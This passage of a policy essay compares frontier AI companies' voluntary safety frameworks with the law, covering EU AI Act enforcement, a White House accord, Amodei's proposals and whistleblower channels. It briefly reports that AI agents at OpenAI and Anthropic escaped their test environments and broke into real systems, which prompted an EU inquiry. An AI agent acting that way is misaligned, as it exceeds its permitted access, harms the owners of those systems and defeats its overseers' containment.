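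Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents that the law covers. GovAI notes that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, and the RSP refers readers to separate frameworks for laws such as SB 53. Breaking the RSP therefore doesn't automatically violate SB 53. OpenAI's arrangement is a little different. When it announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document applies the "relevant parts" of that approach to legal requirements.

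Companies have a decent reason to keep two documents, because if every internal goal became legally binding on publication, lawyers would advise them to publish fewer goals. But readers may mistake a voluntary promise for a legal obligation. Companies could prevent this by stating beside each commitment whether it belongs to the legal framework. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk should also limit what a company can claim in its voluntary policy.

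### The EU's powers and its inquiry

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market, as The Next Web describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). This is a stronger power than any outside reviewer at Anthropic has, and the only one here that lets an outsider keep a model out of a large market without the company's agreement.

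Its first big test may come from the agents that escaped their test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-October, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as December. As of December 5, the investigations are only planned, and nobody has found that either company broke the law.

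Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests at all, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory. Without it, a developer might need to satisfy a regulator before finding out what its model could do.

The exemption fits these incidents less well because it doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents broke into real systems. The companies could reply that they never intended a real-world test, and that an accident doesn't turn a simulation into one. It also matters whether each model was already on the European market when it was tested. If the Commission loses this argument, European law would have the least control over models that companies are testing with reduced safeguards, and the summer's worst failures occurred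 in such tests.

### The White House accord

In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The White House set deadlines on December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

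The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. This order is defensible, since an auditor can spend that month learning how the company works. But a company that already has an auditor and controls will probably want standards that both can meet easily. The standards will be more useful if they settle who may dismiss the auditor and whether the auditor can publish a critical finding. Otherwise, a company could meet the December deadline with an auditor who reports privately to its executives.

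The accord may still spread a practice faster than a law would, since its first deadline came only about three months after signing. But a signatory can miss the deadline without breaking any law.

### Amodei's proposals and regulatory capture

In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier of AI. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

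Laws and outside reviews mostly apply to models that already exist. Giving someone outside the company the power to block training would fill this gap, which is the largest in the existing checks.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes a regulator that ends up serving the industry it oversees, often because the largest companies helped write its rules. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and hosts outside evaluators, so a law requiring both would cost it little, but could cost a smaller rival much more. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 4% for one earning $500 million.

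The objection has less force against the waiting period. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of the leader's advantage if its rivals had not yet built a model that triggered the rule. If everyone had to wait equally, though, the companies would keep their relative positions and avoid some of the cost of competing. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, but that doesn't settle whether the objection applies, since companies can agree on a rule because it is wise or because it suits them all.

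Amodei's stake in these rules doesn't make them bad, but it is a reason to keep him and his competitors from deciding how the rules work. A law could exempt small developers, let a public body choose the evaluators, and bar those evaluators from taking jobs at the companies for a year or two. If Anthropic resisted such terms, Sacks's objection would look much stronger.

### A staff report at Anthropic

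Reviewers and regulators often depend on a company's employees to tell them about problems. For example, an engineer at Anthropic might notice that a safety filter described in the latest Risk Report has been off for two weeks.

The engineer can report it under their own name or anonymously. The anonymous channel runs on software from NAVEX, an outside firm. By default, the report goes to the RSO, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI. Anthropic then has to investigate promptly, correct the problem if the report is substantiated, and document what it found. The Board gets a quarterly update on all these reports, including those the company rejected. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the Board promptly and may also inform the public.

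It's good that the update must include rejected reports, because otherwise an executive could keep a complaint from the directors by dismissing it. But the RSP doesn't require Anthropic to send these updates to the trust, whose members are more independent of management than some directors are.

The RSO is an awkward default recipient because the same person interprets the policy. For example, an employee who thought Anthropic had published its analysis of Claude Mythos too late would be disputing how the company read its 30-day clause. Many reports about the policy are therefore partly about the RSO, even if they don't name the RSO.

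Anthropic has improved the rules for such cases. Its 2025 policy promised a process for staff to notify the RSO anonymously and called for a way to escalate reports about the RSO's conduct to one or more directors. These terms were in force when the company published its reporting policy in December 2025. A report about the RSO could therefore reach the Board, but "escalate" suggests that somebody else might handle it first.

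In February 2026, Anthropic revised the reporting policy to match version 3.0 of the RSP and published the revision on March 24. The revised policy has more reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help people who have noticed something odd but don't want to accuse anyone.

The current RSP requires more than one possible recipient for staff reports, including an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the Board. This is clearer than a promise to escalate, but it doesn't expressly exclude the RSO from receiving the report, and the Board member could be the chief executive. A better rule would send the report to a director who doesn't work for the company and keep it from the person it concerns.

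The reporting policy has its own exception form. Some exceptions would be harmless, such as extra time for a complicated investigation. An exception to the rules on who receives a report would be much more serious, because it could disable the channel staff use to report other overrides. Nobody named in a report should be able to approve an exception that affects it.

AIWI points out that this is only a partial whistleblowing policy, covering suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic deals with other misconduct and violations of law under policies that it had not published when AIWI wrote. But the channel seems to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations as well as employees, so an outside evaluator who finds a problem during a test may be able to report it without first deciding whether to publish.

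### OpenAI's policy and the law

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a possible violation under the general Raising Concerns Policy, which includes an anonymous hotline. OpenAI promises to investigate reports and take proportionate action on substantiated ones. Unlike Anthropic's RSP, the framework doesn't include a quarterly update to the Board on such reports or a special rule for complaints about the people who run the safety process. If a member of the Safety Advisory Group had ignored a test result, an employee would have to rely on the general policy to keep the complaint away from that person. Employees can also request a summary of test results and the group's recommendations, which could help them notice a problem.

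In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from those promises, and in October it published its Raising Concerns Policy. Anthropic's RSP now rules out non-disparagement terms that would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns or from disclosing that those terms exist.

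An internal policy against retaliation is weak protection when the company decides whether it has retaliated. California's SB 53 lets certain employees go to court. It protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

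Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Anthropic's RSP doesn't state this exclusion. The exclusion would cover an RSO only if the RSO is also an officer or director, and the RSP describes the RSO only as a designated member of staff.

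The act's special protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator on a biology team would qualify, but a salesperson who saw an alarming email probably would not, and neither would a contractor. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, which could include a failure to follow the framework required by SB 53. A breach of the RSP alone may not count, so an employee's protection may depend on whether the company broke its voluntary policy or the framework the law requires.

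European protection is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors as well as employees. They can report to the authorities without first using the company's channel, and the Commission's AI Office has an anonymous tool for these reports. A contractor who used Anthropic's models while the biology filters were off might have had good reason to use that tool, if they were in Europe and knew the filters should have been on.
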